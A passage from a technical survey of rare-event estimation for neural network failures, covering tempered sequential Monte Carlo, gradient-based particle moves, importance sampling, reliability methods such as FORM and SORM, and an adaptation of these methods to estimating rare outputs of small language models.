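| ResNet50 | 0.03 | 1,434 | 31.4 s | 71% |
| ResNet50 | 0.06 | 1,160 | 25.5 s | 59% |

Plain sampling would need 4.6 × 10¹⁵ draws without a failure to show with 99% confidence that p is below 10⁻¹⁵. Last Particle averaged between 1,000 and 1,600 calls per decision.

The test's refusals are more reliable than its certificates. At ε = 0.06, it found misclassified inputs around half of the MobileNet images and 41% of the ResNet50 images, and each of those inputs proves that the refusal was correct. The certificates depend on 20 moves being enough to produce a nearly independent image with more than a hundred thousand pixel values. The researchers couldn't check the certificates against ERAN, which barely scales to inputs of this size. Like Webb and colleagues, they suggest using the network's gradient to guide the moves.

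## Moving particles with the network's gradient

The gradient of the score with respect to the input measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the score. Backpropagation, which is used to train networks, also computes this gradient. Tit and colleagues count each gradient computation as two calls. In their 2023 paper, they used the gradient to steer particles towards failures, which required replacing the hard levels of multilevel splitting with a series of smooth distributions.

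### Why random moves are slow

In 784 dimensions, typically only about 1/28 of a random step's length lies along the gradient, and that component is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

Neal, Roberts and Yuen (2012), in *Optimal scaling of random walk Metropolis algorithms with discontinuous target densities*, showed how the best step size shrinks as the number of coordinates n grows, for distributions with independent coordinates. The table compares their results with those for smooth densities and for Langevin moves, which follow the gradient.

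| Move and distribution | Best step per coordinate | Moves needed grow as | Growth at n = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, density with sharp edges | Shrinks as 1/n | n² | 615,000 |
| Random walk, smooth density | Shrinks as 1/√n | n | 784 |
| Langevin, smooth density | Shrinks as 1/n^(1/6) | n^(1/3) | 9 |

The last column gives growth rates and not actual numbers of moves, since each rate also has an unknown constant.

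The image tests of Webb and colleagues use uniform noise in a box, so the density drops abruptly to zero at the edges. Their target acceptance rate of 23.4% is optimal for smooth densities, but Neal and colleagues put the optimum for a box at 13.5%. Simulations in *Exploring the generalizability of the optimal 0.234 acceptance rate in random-walk Metropolis* (2024) also showed that the best rate for a box changes considerably with dimension.

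Working in Gaussian space removes the boundaries of the box, but particles must still stay above each level. For the flat-boundary classifier at p = 10⁻¹², the boundary lies at distance 7.03. If a particle is on that boundary, a Gaussian move of strength a = 1 has only a 0.2% chance of staying above the level. With a = 0.2 the chance rises to 24%, but an accepted move keeps 98% of the old position. The input dimension doesn't change these chances, because only one direction affects the score. In a deep network many directions affect it, so dimension can add to the difficulty.

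Hard levels also make the gradient of the log target density useless for guiding particles. Above a level, the target density is proportional to the Gaussian density, so this gradient is −x, which doesn't depend on the network. Below the level, the density is zero and its logarithm has no gradient.

### The tempered path

Tit and colleagues replace the levels with a penalty on correctly classified inputs. They define the potential

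V(x) = max(0, −s(x)),

which is zero for a misclassified input and otherwise equals the lead of the original class. For any β ≥ 0, the tempered distribution has density

π_β(x) = exp(−βV(x)) φ(x) / Z_β,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Z_β is the normalising constant, the number that makes the total probability 1. It equals the average of exp(−βV(X)) over Gaussian inputs.

At β = 0 there is no penalty, so Z_0 = 1. As β grows, exp(−βV) stays at 1 for failures and tends to 0 for inputs with a negative score. So Z_β falls towards p, and π_β approaches the Gaussian restricted to the failures.

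There is no need to take β to infinity. Failures keep a weight of exactly 1 at every β, so their share of π_β is p/Z_β, and

p = Z_β × (share of π_β that fails).

For the flat-boundary classifier with p = 3 × 10⁻⁷, Z_β has an exact formula, which gives these values.

| β | Z_β | Share of π_β that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00003% |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.09% |
| 5 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 13% |
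| 10 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 50% |
| 20 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 74% |

By β = 5, failures are common enough to count directly.

### One iteration

The algorithm is a sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) method, so it moves a set of particles through a series of distributions. Its main settings are the number of particles N, the share α used to choose β, the number of moves M, and the share r of failures at which it stops.

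1. Draw N Gaussian particles. Set β to zero and the running estimate to 1.
2. If at least a share r of the particles fail, stop and report the running estimate times that share.
3. Choose the next value, β′. Each particle x_i then has weight w_i = exp(−(β′ − β)V(x_i)).
4. Multiply the running estimate by the average weight, which estimates Z_β′/Z_β.
5. Keep each particle with probability w_i divided by the largest weight. Replace the others with copies of survivors chosen at random.
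6. Move every particle M times with a kernel that leaves π_β′ unchanged. Set β to β′ and return to step 2.

The algorithm also stops after a maximum number of iterations, so it can return zero. (The paper's description of step 5 gives the survival probability as the probability of killing a particle, but its pseudocode has it the right way round.)

Step 3 uses the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

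The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single particle has nearly all the weight. The algorithm uses bisection to find the β′ at which the ESS is αN. Tit and colleagues found that α between 0.8 and 0.95 gave a good balance of speed and accuracy.

When every weight is 0 or 1, the ESS is the number of particles with weight 1, so adaptive multilevel splitting follows the same rule with ρ in place of α. If every draw were independent, each factor would add (1 − α)/(αN) to the relative variance, as in splitting.

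On the flat-boundary example with α = 0.85, about twelve iterations bring β to 5.7, where a fifth of the particles fail. The relative variance under perfect sampling is then about 6/N, compared with 56/N for splitting with ρ = 0.1. Splitting needs only seven levels, but tempering still moves only about a fifth as many particles in total for the same accuracy. This advantage comes from the smooth weights and does not require gradients.

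### Four particles by hand

Suppose that N = 4, α = 0.9 and β = 0, and that the particles score −1, −2, −3 and −4. The target ESS is 3.6. Trying β′ = 1 gives an ESS of 2.1, which is too low. Trying β′ = 0.30 gives

ESS = (0.74 + 0.55 + 0.41 + 0.30)² / (0.74² + 0.55² + 0.41² + 0.30²) ≈ 3.6.

The algorithm draws a uniform random number for each particle and keeps it if the number is no larger than the particle's survival probability.

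| Particle | V | Weight | Survival probability | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.52 | Survives |
| 2 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.63 | Survives |
| 3 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.81 | Dies |
| 4 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.30 | Survives |

The average weight is 0.50, so the running estimate drops from 1 to 0.50. The algorithm replaces particle 3 with a copy of one of the other three, say particle 1. The scores are now −1, −2, −1 and −4. The moves then separate the two identical particles, and the next iteration starts from the new scores.

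Particle 4 survived although it had the lowest score. Splitting would have removed it first, while tempering only makes its survival less likely.

### Langevin and Hamiltonian moves

Both kinds of move use the function

U(x) = βV(x) + ‖x‖²/2,

which is −log π_β(x) up to a constant. Its gradient is x − β∇s(x) for a correctly classified input and simply x for a misclassified one.

A Langevin move takes a small step down this gradient and adds noise:

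x′ = x − (h²/2)∇U(x) + hξ,

where h is the step size and ξ is a new standard Gaussian vector. For a correctly classified input, one part of the step pulls the particle back towards the origin, where the Gaussian density is highest, and another pushes it towards a higher score. On the flat boundary these two forces balance where u·x = β, so raising β from 0 to 5 carries the particles from around the origin to the boundary.

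The drift makes some moves more likely than their reverse. To correct for this, the Metropolis–Hastings step now accepts x′ with probability

min( 1, π_β(x′) q(x | x′) / [π_β(x) q(x′ | x)] ),

where q(x′ | x) is the density of proposing x′ from x.

A Hamiltonian move treats the particle as a ball rolling over a landscape of height U:

1. Draw a random velocity v from the standard Gaussian distribution.
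2. Change v by −(h/2)∇U(x), move x by hv, then change v by −(h/2)∇U(x) at the new position. Do this L times.
3. Accept the final position with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), where H = U(x) + ‖v‖²/2 is the total energy.

An exact simulation would keep H constant, so the algorithm would accept every proposal. Rejections correct for the error introduced by finite steps. With L = 1, the proposal is the Langevin move. A larger L lets the particle travel further before it gets a new random velocity, but each step requires computing another gradient.

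The Hamiltonian steps preserve volume, so they need only first derivatives of the score. Simply pushing every particle uphill would squeeze the particles together and distort their distribution, and correcting for the distortion would require second derivatives.

The gradient of U jumps at the boundary, where the term β∇s disappears. A larger β makes this jump bigger, so the algorithm generally needs smaller steps to avoid rejections. Stopping at a moderate β helps here too. Tit and colleagues adjust h and L for each particle during the run, favouring values that make particles travel further. On MNIST, their gradient moves needed far fewer iterations than random moves.

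### Why the average is right

If the user fixes the values of β in advance, the expected value of the estimate is exactly p for any number of particles. The proof uses the product of the running estimate and the particles' average of some function t. At each β, the expected value of this product is Z_β times the mean of t under π_β.

- At the start, the particles are independent Gaussian draws and the running estimate is 1, so the claim holds.
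- Weighting and copying replace the average of t with the average of w × t, in expectation. Since w is the factor by which the penalty changes between β and β′, this gives Z_β′ times the mean of t under π_β′.
- The moves leave π_β′ unchanged, so they don't alter the expected value.

Let t be 1 for failures and 0 otherwise. The final quantity is then the reported estimate, and its expected value is p, the product of Z_β and the probability that a sample from π_β is a failure.

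The actual algorithm breaks two conditions of this proof. One is that β must not depend on the particles, but the ESS rule chooses it from their scores. *Towards Automatic Model Comparison* (2013) points out that the estimate may then be biased. Salomone, South and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased and Consistent Nested Sampling via Sequential Monte Carlo*, suggest saving the schedule from one run and using it unchanged in a second. *Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2024) extends this to a series of rounds, each with a schedule learned from the round before and an unbiased estimate at the end. Even without a second run, Beskos, Jasra and colleagues (2013) proved in *On the Convergence of Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* that estimates with ESS-based schedules converge to the right value as N grows, with approximately normal errors.

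The proof also requires the expected number of copies of each particle to be proportional to its weight, a condition that *Graphical model inference* (2019) states. Step 5 satisfies this condition only approximately. In the four-particle example, particle 1 should have 1.48 copies on average but gets 1.68, which tends to raise the estimate. This error shrinks as N grows. Choosing the replacements from all the particles in proportion to weight removes it, as does multinomial resampling, which draws the whole new set that way. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) uses multinomial resampling in its proof.

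As with Last Particle, an unbiased estimate can be far off in a typical run. The proof of unbiasedness doesn't assume that the particles mix, so it would hold even if they didn't move. If the particles can reach the failures only from a part of the space that contains one random input in 10,000, then 99% of runs with 100 particles return zero, and the rest must average about 100 times p.

The ESS doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on the particles in the run. If they all get stuck at similar scores far from any failure, their weights are nearly equal and the ESS is high.

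### Neural bridge sampling

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) had already used the same path for simulated control systems. Its f(x) measures how safely a simulation goes, and a run fails when f(x) ≤ γ. Setting s(x) = γ − f(x) turns its intermediate densities into exp(−βV) times the input model, as above. It also moves particles with Hamiltonian steps, but it differs in how it chooses β, estimates the ratios and prepares the space for the moves.

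Their rule picks the largest β′ that keeps the average weight at or above α, with a cap on the expected share of failures at the last step. In the four-particle example, α = 0.5 would give almost the same β′ as the ESS rule. Each full iteration multiplies Z by about α, so the number of iterations is close to log p / log α. With α = 0.3 and p = 10⁻⁵, it is nine or ten. *Efficient Sequential Monte-Carlo Samplers for Bayesian Inference* (2015) criticises ESS schedules because the total amount of computation is unknown until the run ends.

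To estimate the ratio Z_β′/Z_β, Tit and colleagues use only the particles from before the move. Bridge sampling also uses those from after it. If x_i are the particles at β and y_i those at β′, the estimate is

Σ √w(x_i) / Σ [1/√w(y_i)].

This can reduce the error when the two distributions overlap well, although a ratio of two random sums is generally not exactly unbiased.

The "neural" part is a normalising flow, an invertible network that Sinha and colleagues train at each stage to map the particles to an approximately standard Gaussian distribution. Hamiltonian moves mix better in this space, and neighbouring distributions overlap more, which makes the ratio estimates more accurate. Training the flow needs no extra simulations, and using it adds only two simulations per particle at each stage.

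The tests covered a two-dimensional toy problem, a small car climbing a hill, two rocket designs landing in gusty wind, and two agents in the CarRacing video game. In each test, every method had the same budget of between 50,000 and 100,000 simulations. The table shows the mean squared relative error over ten runs (lower is better).

| Case | p | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge, no flow | Bridge with flow |
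|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Hill climb | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.095 |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The full method had the lowest error in every case. Without the flow, bridge sampling had lower error than splitting in four cases and higher error in two, so gradients and smooth distributions alone did not reliably improve on splitting. On the hill climb, where the failure region has a very irregular shape, splitting and bridge sampling without the flow both did worse than plain sampling.

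The racing results are the closest to driving. The two agents had nearly the same average reward, about 900. A run counted as a failure if the agent's reward on a randomly generated track was 150 or less. The full method estimated a clearly lower failure rate for WorldModelRacer than for AttentionAgentRacer, though the relative errors were still large, at 35% and 48% respectively. The game doesn't provide gradients either, so the researchers took them from a Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to past simulations. The random inputs here are 24 numbers that shape the track, so these rates don't measure robustness to noise in the agents' camera images.

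### What the method requires

Gradient moves need a model that is differentiable almost everywhere, and access to its gradient. Ordinary neural networks qualify, but random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers don't. A fitted substitute like the one in the racing test can supply gradients instead, as long as the accept–reject step still uses the real model. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) makes a similar point about gradient-based methods in general, and adds that learned versions of SMC require extra modelling and optimisation.

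Tit and colleagues have only asymptotic guarantees for their estimates, which become accurate as N grows. They leave finite-sample guarantees, like those of their earlier Last Particle test, to future work. They also have no theoretical rule for choosing α and recommend tuning it for each network architecture. *Tuning Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers via Greedy Incremental Divergence Minimization* (2025) gives a general-purpose method for setting both the temperatures and the step sizes automatically in Langevin-based SMC, but it would need separate tests on classifiers.

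Two papers from 2026 apply sequential methods to language models, whose discrete inputs have no gradient to follow directly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often random text makes a chosen token the model's top prediction. They move the model's internal activations instead of the text, and keep the hard levels of splitting. Their Langevin moves follow the gradient of a distribution fitted to typical activations, and they reject any move that falls below the level. The gradient therefore keeps particles near typical activations but doesn't push them towards the target token.

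This approach depends on how well the fitted distribution matches real activations. Parulekar and Liu traced their worst underestimates to a poor match in the tails of the distribution rather than to slow mixing. Some activations the sampler finds may also not correspond to any possible text. The tests covered only models with one to four layers.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) deals with models whose internals are inaccessible. It returns to subset simulation, with hard levels and random moves in a Gaussian space, so it needs only the model's responses.

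## Importance sampling and the nearest failure point

Sequential methods move their particles to the failures in small steps, and those steps use most of the calls. A user who already knows roughly where the failures lie can instead use importance sampling, which draws inputs there from the start and corrects for the change in distribution afterwards. In good conditions it needs tens of thousands of times fewer calls than splitting, but its estimate can also be half the true p with a small error bar.

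### Weights

Choose a second density q, called the proposal, that produces failures more often than the input model π does. Draw N inputs from q and give each one the weight

w(x) = π(x) / q(x).

The estimate is the average weight, counting correctly classified inputs as zero:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1{s(x_i) ≥ 0} w(x_i).

If q produces an input a thousand times too often, that input counts for a thousandth. The expected value of p̂ is exactly p, because multiplying π/q by q gives back π inside the integral. The only condition is that q must be positive wherever π can produce a failure. The relative variance is

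( E[ 1{s(X) ≥ 0} w(X) ] / p² − 1 ) / N, with X drawn from π,

so large weights on failures are what make the estimate unreliable.

The ideal proposal is π restricted to the failures. Every draw would then have weight p, so a single draw would give p exactly. But writing down that density requires knowing p, so importance sampling uses a simpler density that resembles it, usually a Gaussian.

### The flat boundary in 540 draws

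Take the flat-boundary classifier again, with score u·x − τ and standard Gaussian inputs. The failure nearest to the origin is τu. It is also the most probable one, because the Gaussian density falls with distance. Let q be a Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate, centred at τu. The weights are

w(x) = exp( −τ u·x + τ²/2 ),

and half of all draws fail. The relative variance works out to

( e^(τ²) Φ(−2τ) / Φ(−τ)² − 1 ) / N.

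With τ = 4.75 (p ≈ 10⁻⁶), the relative variance is 5.4/N. About 540 draws give a 10% error, compared with 10⁸ for plain sampling and about 32 million calls for splitting at ρ = 0.1 with 1,000 moves per particle. At p = 10⁻¹² the relative variance is 8.1/N, so 810 draws give the same error. The number of input coordinates does not affect these figures, because the weight depends only on u·x.

These counts leave out the search for τu, which takes one gradient on a flat boundary and many more on a deep network.

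### Estimating p from a distance

Reliability engineers often stop at the nearest failure point and don't sample at all. The first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces the boundary with the flat surface that touches it at that point, which gives

p ≈ Φ(−r),

where r is the point's distance from the origin in Gaussian space. Engineers call it the design point or the most probable point. The formula is the one that predicted a distance from a failure rate, turned round.

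A common search starts anywhere, replaces the score with its linear approximation and jumps to the nearest point where that approximation reaches zero:

x′ = ∇s(x) · [ ∇s(x)·x − s(x) ] / ‖∇s(x)‖².

The search reaches the nearest failure point in one step if the boundary is flat. If the boundary is curved, it repeats the step until the point stops moving, which may never happen.

The second-order method (SORM) also uses the boundary's curvature. One standard version is

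p ≈ Φ(−r) × Π (1 + r κ_i)^(−1/2),

where κ_i are the curvatures of the boundary at the nearest point in its n − 1 directions, counted as positive when the boundary bends away from the origin. Bending away makes the failure region smaller, so p falls.

For the 784-pixel classifier with uniform noise, the boundary is flat in pixel space but curved in Gaussian space. The nearest failure has every Gaussian coordinate equal to 0.674, so r is 0.674 × 28 = 18.9. FORM then gives a p of about 10⁻⁷⁹, which is 62 orders of magnitude too high, since the true value is near 10⁻¹⁴¹. Each of the 783 curvatures is only 0.024, but together they bring the SORM estimate down to about 10⁻¹⁴³, within a factor of roughly a hundred of the true value.

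SORM did well there because the classifier is smooth and has a single failure region. Many image classifiers instead use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so their scores are piecewise linear. With Gaussian noise, the change of variables adds no curvature, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. SORM then gives the same answer as FORM, even if the boundary as a whole wraps around the input.

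Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, list high dimension, strong nonlinearity and multiple most probable points as the conditions that make FORM and SORM inaccurate. Deep classifiers can meet all three. Tit (2024), in *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation*, also stresses that traditional reliability methods are hard to apply to the high-dimensional data of deep learning.

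Importance sampling uses the same nearest failure point, but it runs the network on every draw, so it doesn't need to assume that the boundary is flat. Curvature makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it.

### A missed region

Suppose the flat-boundary classifier also fails on the opposite side, wherever u·x ≤ −τ. With τ = 4.75, p doubles to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the user has found only the first region and keeps the proposal centred at τu, a draw lands in the second region with probability Φ(−9.5), or about 10⁻²¹, so in practice none does. The estimate is then about 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10%.

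Neither the weights nor a repeated run would reveal the mistake. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because any draw that reached the other side would have a weight of at least 5 × 10¹⁴. The true relative variance is about 8 × 10²⁰/N, compared with 5 × 10⁵/N for plain sampling. Bai and colleagues warn about this case, in which two separate failure regions are nearly the same distance away and the proposal covers only one.

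A user who knows both centres can draw half the inputs from a Gaussian at τu and half from one at −τu, and compute every weight with the average of the two densities as q. This brings the relative variance back to 5.4/N. The averaging matters because a draw from one Gaussian that lands in the other's region then gets an ordinary weight instead of an enormous one. Helal and Elvira use this "deterministic mixture" weighting in a method that runs many proposals at once and moves them through the levels of subset simulation. They designed it because methods that update a single proposal can converge on one failure region and miss the others. In their reliability benchmarks, it gave more accurate estimates than competing methods while using fewer samples.

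The remaining difficulty is knowing how many regions exist, which Chiron (2023) describes as particularly hard when the system is a black box. Chiron's *Estimation de probabilité de défaillance et de sa sensibilité locale* develops a method that identifies regions one after another and samples from all of them.

A partial safeguard is to draw a tenth of the samples from the original input model. No weight can then exceed 10, which prevents extremely large variance. But it would still take about 10 million samples to find an unknown failure region with a probability of 10⁻⁶, because only the samples from the original model can land in it.

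### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds the centre of the proposal by sampling, without gradients. In its simplest form it keeps the variance at 1 and adjusts only the centre m:

1. Start with m at the origin.
2. Draw N inputs from the Gaussian centred at m and score them. Set the level L to the score of the input ranked ρN from the top, or to zero if that score is above zero.
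3. Give every input that scores at least L its weight π/q, and move m to the weighted average of these inputs.
4. If L is below zero, return to step 2. Otherwise, draw a new sample from the latest Gaussian and compute the importance sampling estimate.

The weighted average in step 3 estimates the centre that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Gaussian and the input model restricted to scores above L. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and minimising it amounts to minimising a cross-entropy.

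On the flat boundary at τ = 4.75 with ρ = 0.1 and a very large sample, the centre moves along u from 0 to 1.75, 3.32, 4.80 and finally 4.95, slightly beyond the boundary. The relative variance is again 5.4/N. The levels resemble those of splitting, but each round draws independent inputs, so there are no long chains of moves.

With a realistic sample, the method works poorly in high dimension. The score depends on only one direction, but step 3 has to estimate the centre in all n dimensions. If K inputs survive with equal weights, their average has a random error of about 1/√K in each coordinate, so the total error has a squared length of about n/K. An error of squared length d² at right angles to u multiplies the first term of the relative variance by e^(d²). For 784 pixels and 100 survivors, this factor is e^7.84, or about 2,500, and the final estimate needs 1.6 million draws instead of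 540. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and the same number of survivors, the factor is about 2 × 10¹³, which makes the method far worse than plain sampling.

This is weight degeneracy, where a handful of draws have nearly all the weight. A run usually misses the largest weights, so the estimate tends to be too low.

Keeping the factor down to e takes about as many survivors as there are coordinates. At ρ = 0.1 that means roughly 8,000 draws per round for MNIST, 31,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 million for an ImageNet classifier with 150,000 input values. Unequal weights raise these numbers, and so does adapting the Gaussian's spread, which is even more sensitive to error than its centre. In 784 dimensions, a proposal 10% too wide in every coordinate needs around 160,000 times as many draws. Helal and Elvira treat anything above about 20 dimensions as high-dimensional, and shrink their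 covariance estimates towards a simpler form to limit the degeneracy.

### Letting an attack find the centre

A neural network offers a more direct way to find the centre. An attack that minimises the Euclidean length of a perturbation is already searching for the nearest failure, and with Gaussian noise the nearest failure is the most probable one. In its simplest form, an attack-driven estimator works as follows:

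1. Write the score as a function of a standard Gaussian vector, using the change of variables if the noise is uniform.
2. Run an attack on that function to find a failure a with the smallest possible length.
3. Draw N inputs from the Gaussian with centre a and variance 1.
4. Average the weights exp(−a·x + ‖a‖²/2) of the draws that fail, counting the others as zero.

A common kind of attack limits the largest change to any one pixel and moves nearly every pixel by that amount, so the failure it finds may be much farther away in Euclidean distance than the nearest one. For uniform noise, the attack should measure distance in Gaussian space, where the edge of a pixel's range is infinitely far away.

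Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, compared this approach with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy sampling. They report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for a variety of models, but acknowledge that the method depends on how effective the attack is and cannot handle very high-dimensional inputs such as ImageNet images. *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package from the French defence company Thales, also offers FORM and importance sampling estimators that start from a most probable failure point, which the user can find with a Newton search or with attacks from the Foolbox library.

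The flat boundary shows how close the attack has to get to the nearest failure point. The attack may find a boundary point somewhat further from the origin than the nearest one. The table gives the number of draws needed for a 10% error when the proposal is centred at that further point.

| Extra distance | Draws at p = 10⁻⁶ | Draws at p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 810 |
| 5% | 6,300 | 144,000 |
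| 10% | 73,000 | 29 million |
| 20% | 13 million | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| Plain sampling, for comparison | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ |

The rarer the failures, the more precisely an attack must locate the nearest failure point for importance sampling to work. At a failure probability of 10⁻¹², an attack that overshoots that point by 20% is useless for this purpose, though it still fools the network with a small change.

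The input dimension doesn't appear in the table, so it can't by itself explain the trouble with ImageNet that Tit and Furon acknowledge. Attacks may leave a larger relative gap when they have 150,000 values to adjust. Alternatively, most failures from random noise may lie in many other directions. A Gaussian around one adversarial example would then cover only a small part of p, and a better attack wouldn't help.

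If the attack finds no failure, the sampler has no centre to use. The SMC method of Tit and colleagues uses the same gradients to move many particles, so it doesn't depend on a single search.

### Finding every dominating point

Bai and colleagues replace the attack with an exact search that runs until it has covered every failure region. Their method applies to Gaussian inputs and to predictors made of linear pieces, which include ReLU networks and random forests (groups of decision trees that vote on the answer).

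For a standard Gaussian input, the search runs like this:

1. Find the failure a₁ nearest to the origin.
2. Exclude the half-space beyond a₁, which contains every x with a₁·(x − a₁) ≥ 0.
3. Find the nearest failure among the inputs that remain, and exclude its half-space as well.
4. Repeat until no failures remain.

The dominating points are the points found, after dropping any unnecessary ones. The proposal is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred at each point. If the failure region is convex, one point is enough, because the whole region lies beyond the flat surface that touches it there. The classifier that fails on both sides has two dominating points.

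The half-spaces limit the importance weights. A draw x from the Gaussian centred at a_i has weight exp(−a_i·x + ‖a_i‖²/2) relative to that Gaussian. In the half-space beyond a_i, this weight is at most exp(−‖a_i‖²/2), which is very small. A failure outside every half-space would have no such limit, which is how the weight of 5 × 10¹⁴ arose.

Each search is a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The trick is to describe each ReLU, y = max(0, z), with one extra variable b that is either 0 or 1. If M is a number larger than |z| can ever be, the conditions

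y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ M b, y ≤ z + M(1 − b)

force y to be 0 when b = 0 and to be z when b = 1. Everything else in the network is linear, so a standard solver can find the nearest failure exactly. Random forests also fit this format.

The resulting guarantee is asymptotic optimality. Bai and colleagues let the failure threshold γ rise, so that p shrinks towards zero, and prove that

log E[Z²] / log E[Z] → 2,

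where Z is the contribution of a single draw. In their setting, the number of draws needed for a given relative error then grows at most like a power of γ, whereas with plain sampling it grows exponentially. The flat boundary behaves in this way, with a relative variance that increases roughly as 1.25τ. It doesn't meet the stricter standard of bounded relative error, under which the number of draws would stop growing altogether.

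This theorem describes a limit, but a classifier has one fixed threshold, so it doesn't determine how many draws a particular network needs. For that network, the practical assurance comes from the solver, which proves that no failure lies outside the half-spaces. None of the other estimators discussed so far can rule out a missed region this way.

The proof takes as much computation as complete verification, and the solver has to run again for every dominating point. There can be many of these points. A 784-pixel classifier that failed whenever any single pixel moved too far in either direction would have 1,568. Bai and colleagues demonstrate the method on a classification model from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which is much smaller than an ImageNet network. The method also doesn't handle uniform noise, because the change of variables turns the network's flat pieces into curved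 ones.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a logit to every token that could come next. Its input is discrete, so there is no nearest failure in the Euclidean sense and no Gaussian to shift. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, adapted importance sampling to this case in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, which estimates how often random text makes a chosen target token the model's top prediction. ARC studied the problem because some behaviour may be too harmful to allow even once in deployment, and too rare to show up in testing.

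The tests used models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, random English words, and random pieces of Python code ending in a colon. In every distribution, each token is independent of the others. ARC measured the true probabilities of output tokens with very large plain samples, then picked 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget equivalent to about 65,000 model calls. A plain sample of that size has a 48% chance of producing a target with probability 10⁻⁵ at least once, but the chance is below 1% for a target with probability 10⁻⁷.

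ARC compared two importance samplers. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent and changes the token probabilities at each one. If π_i(v) is the original probability of token v at position i, the new probability is

q_i(v) ∝ π_i(v) exp( g_i(v) / T ).

Here g_i(v) is an average gradient that estimates how much token v at position i would raise the target's logit, and the temperature T controls how strongly the proposal favours tokens with high scores. If one token scores 2T higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Multiplying a standard Gaussian density by exp(a·x) shifts its centre to a, so ITGIS is the discrete counterpart of moving the Gaussian to the boundary.

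ITGIS misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens. If the target is likely only when the last two tokens match, no change to the separate probabilities can capture that. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole text x by the target's logit z_t(x):

q(x) ∝ π(x) exp( z_t(x) / T ).

This is nearly the tempered distribution used for classifiers, with 1/T in place of β, except that MHIS uses one temperature from the start instead of reaching it in stages. It samples from q with a random walk that replaces one token at a time. It uses the gradient to propose replacements, a method adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for prompts that make a model break its rules.

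The other two methods use what ARC calls activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random text, fit a distribution to its internal activations or logits, and estimate the target's probability from the tail of that distribution, without needing to find a text that produces the target.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), the simple version, records the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit, fits a normal distribution to it, and calculates how often the gap would reach zero. ARC used a slightly different formula for the tail. The flat-boundary classifier's score is exactly normal under Gaussian noise, so a normal distribution would be the right model for it.

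Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the vector of activations just before the model computes its logits and splits it into two uncorrelated parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing the rest. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so a sample of 65,000 texts gives about 4 billion artificial vectors. QLD then reports the share of these vectors that would produce the target. Sorting the first parts avoids checking every pair. If activations are Gaussian, the chosen direction points to the most probable vector that produces the target, which corresponds to FORM's design point but lies in the network's activation space.

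Uncorrelated parts need not be independent, especially in the tails, so QLD can be wrong no matter how many texts it uses. Consistent with this, both importance samplers beat QLD. QLD beat GLD, which was barely better than predicting the best single constant for every target. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC suggests that larger models are less well approximated by linear functions and depend more on interactions between tokens. Performance also varied considerably between the eight distributions.

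The scoring complicates these comparisons. ARC measured error with the Itakura–Saito loss, R − ln R − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate. A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate only 1.4. The published footnote inverts this ratio, presumably by mistake, since only true over estimated gives the proper scoring rule that ARC describes. An estimate of zero would give an infinite loss, so ARC first adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted curve of the form ax^c + b. The results therefore show how informative each method's output is after calibration against known probabilities. Someone estimating an unknown probability would have to rely on a calibration from other cases.

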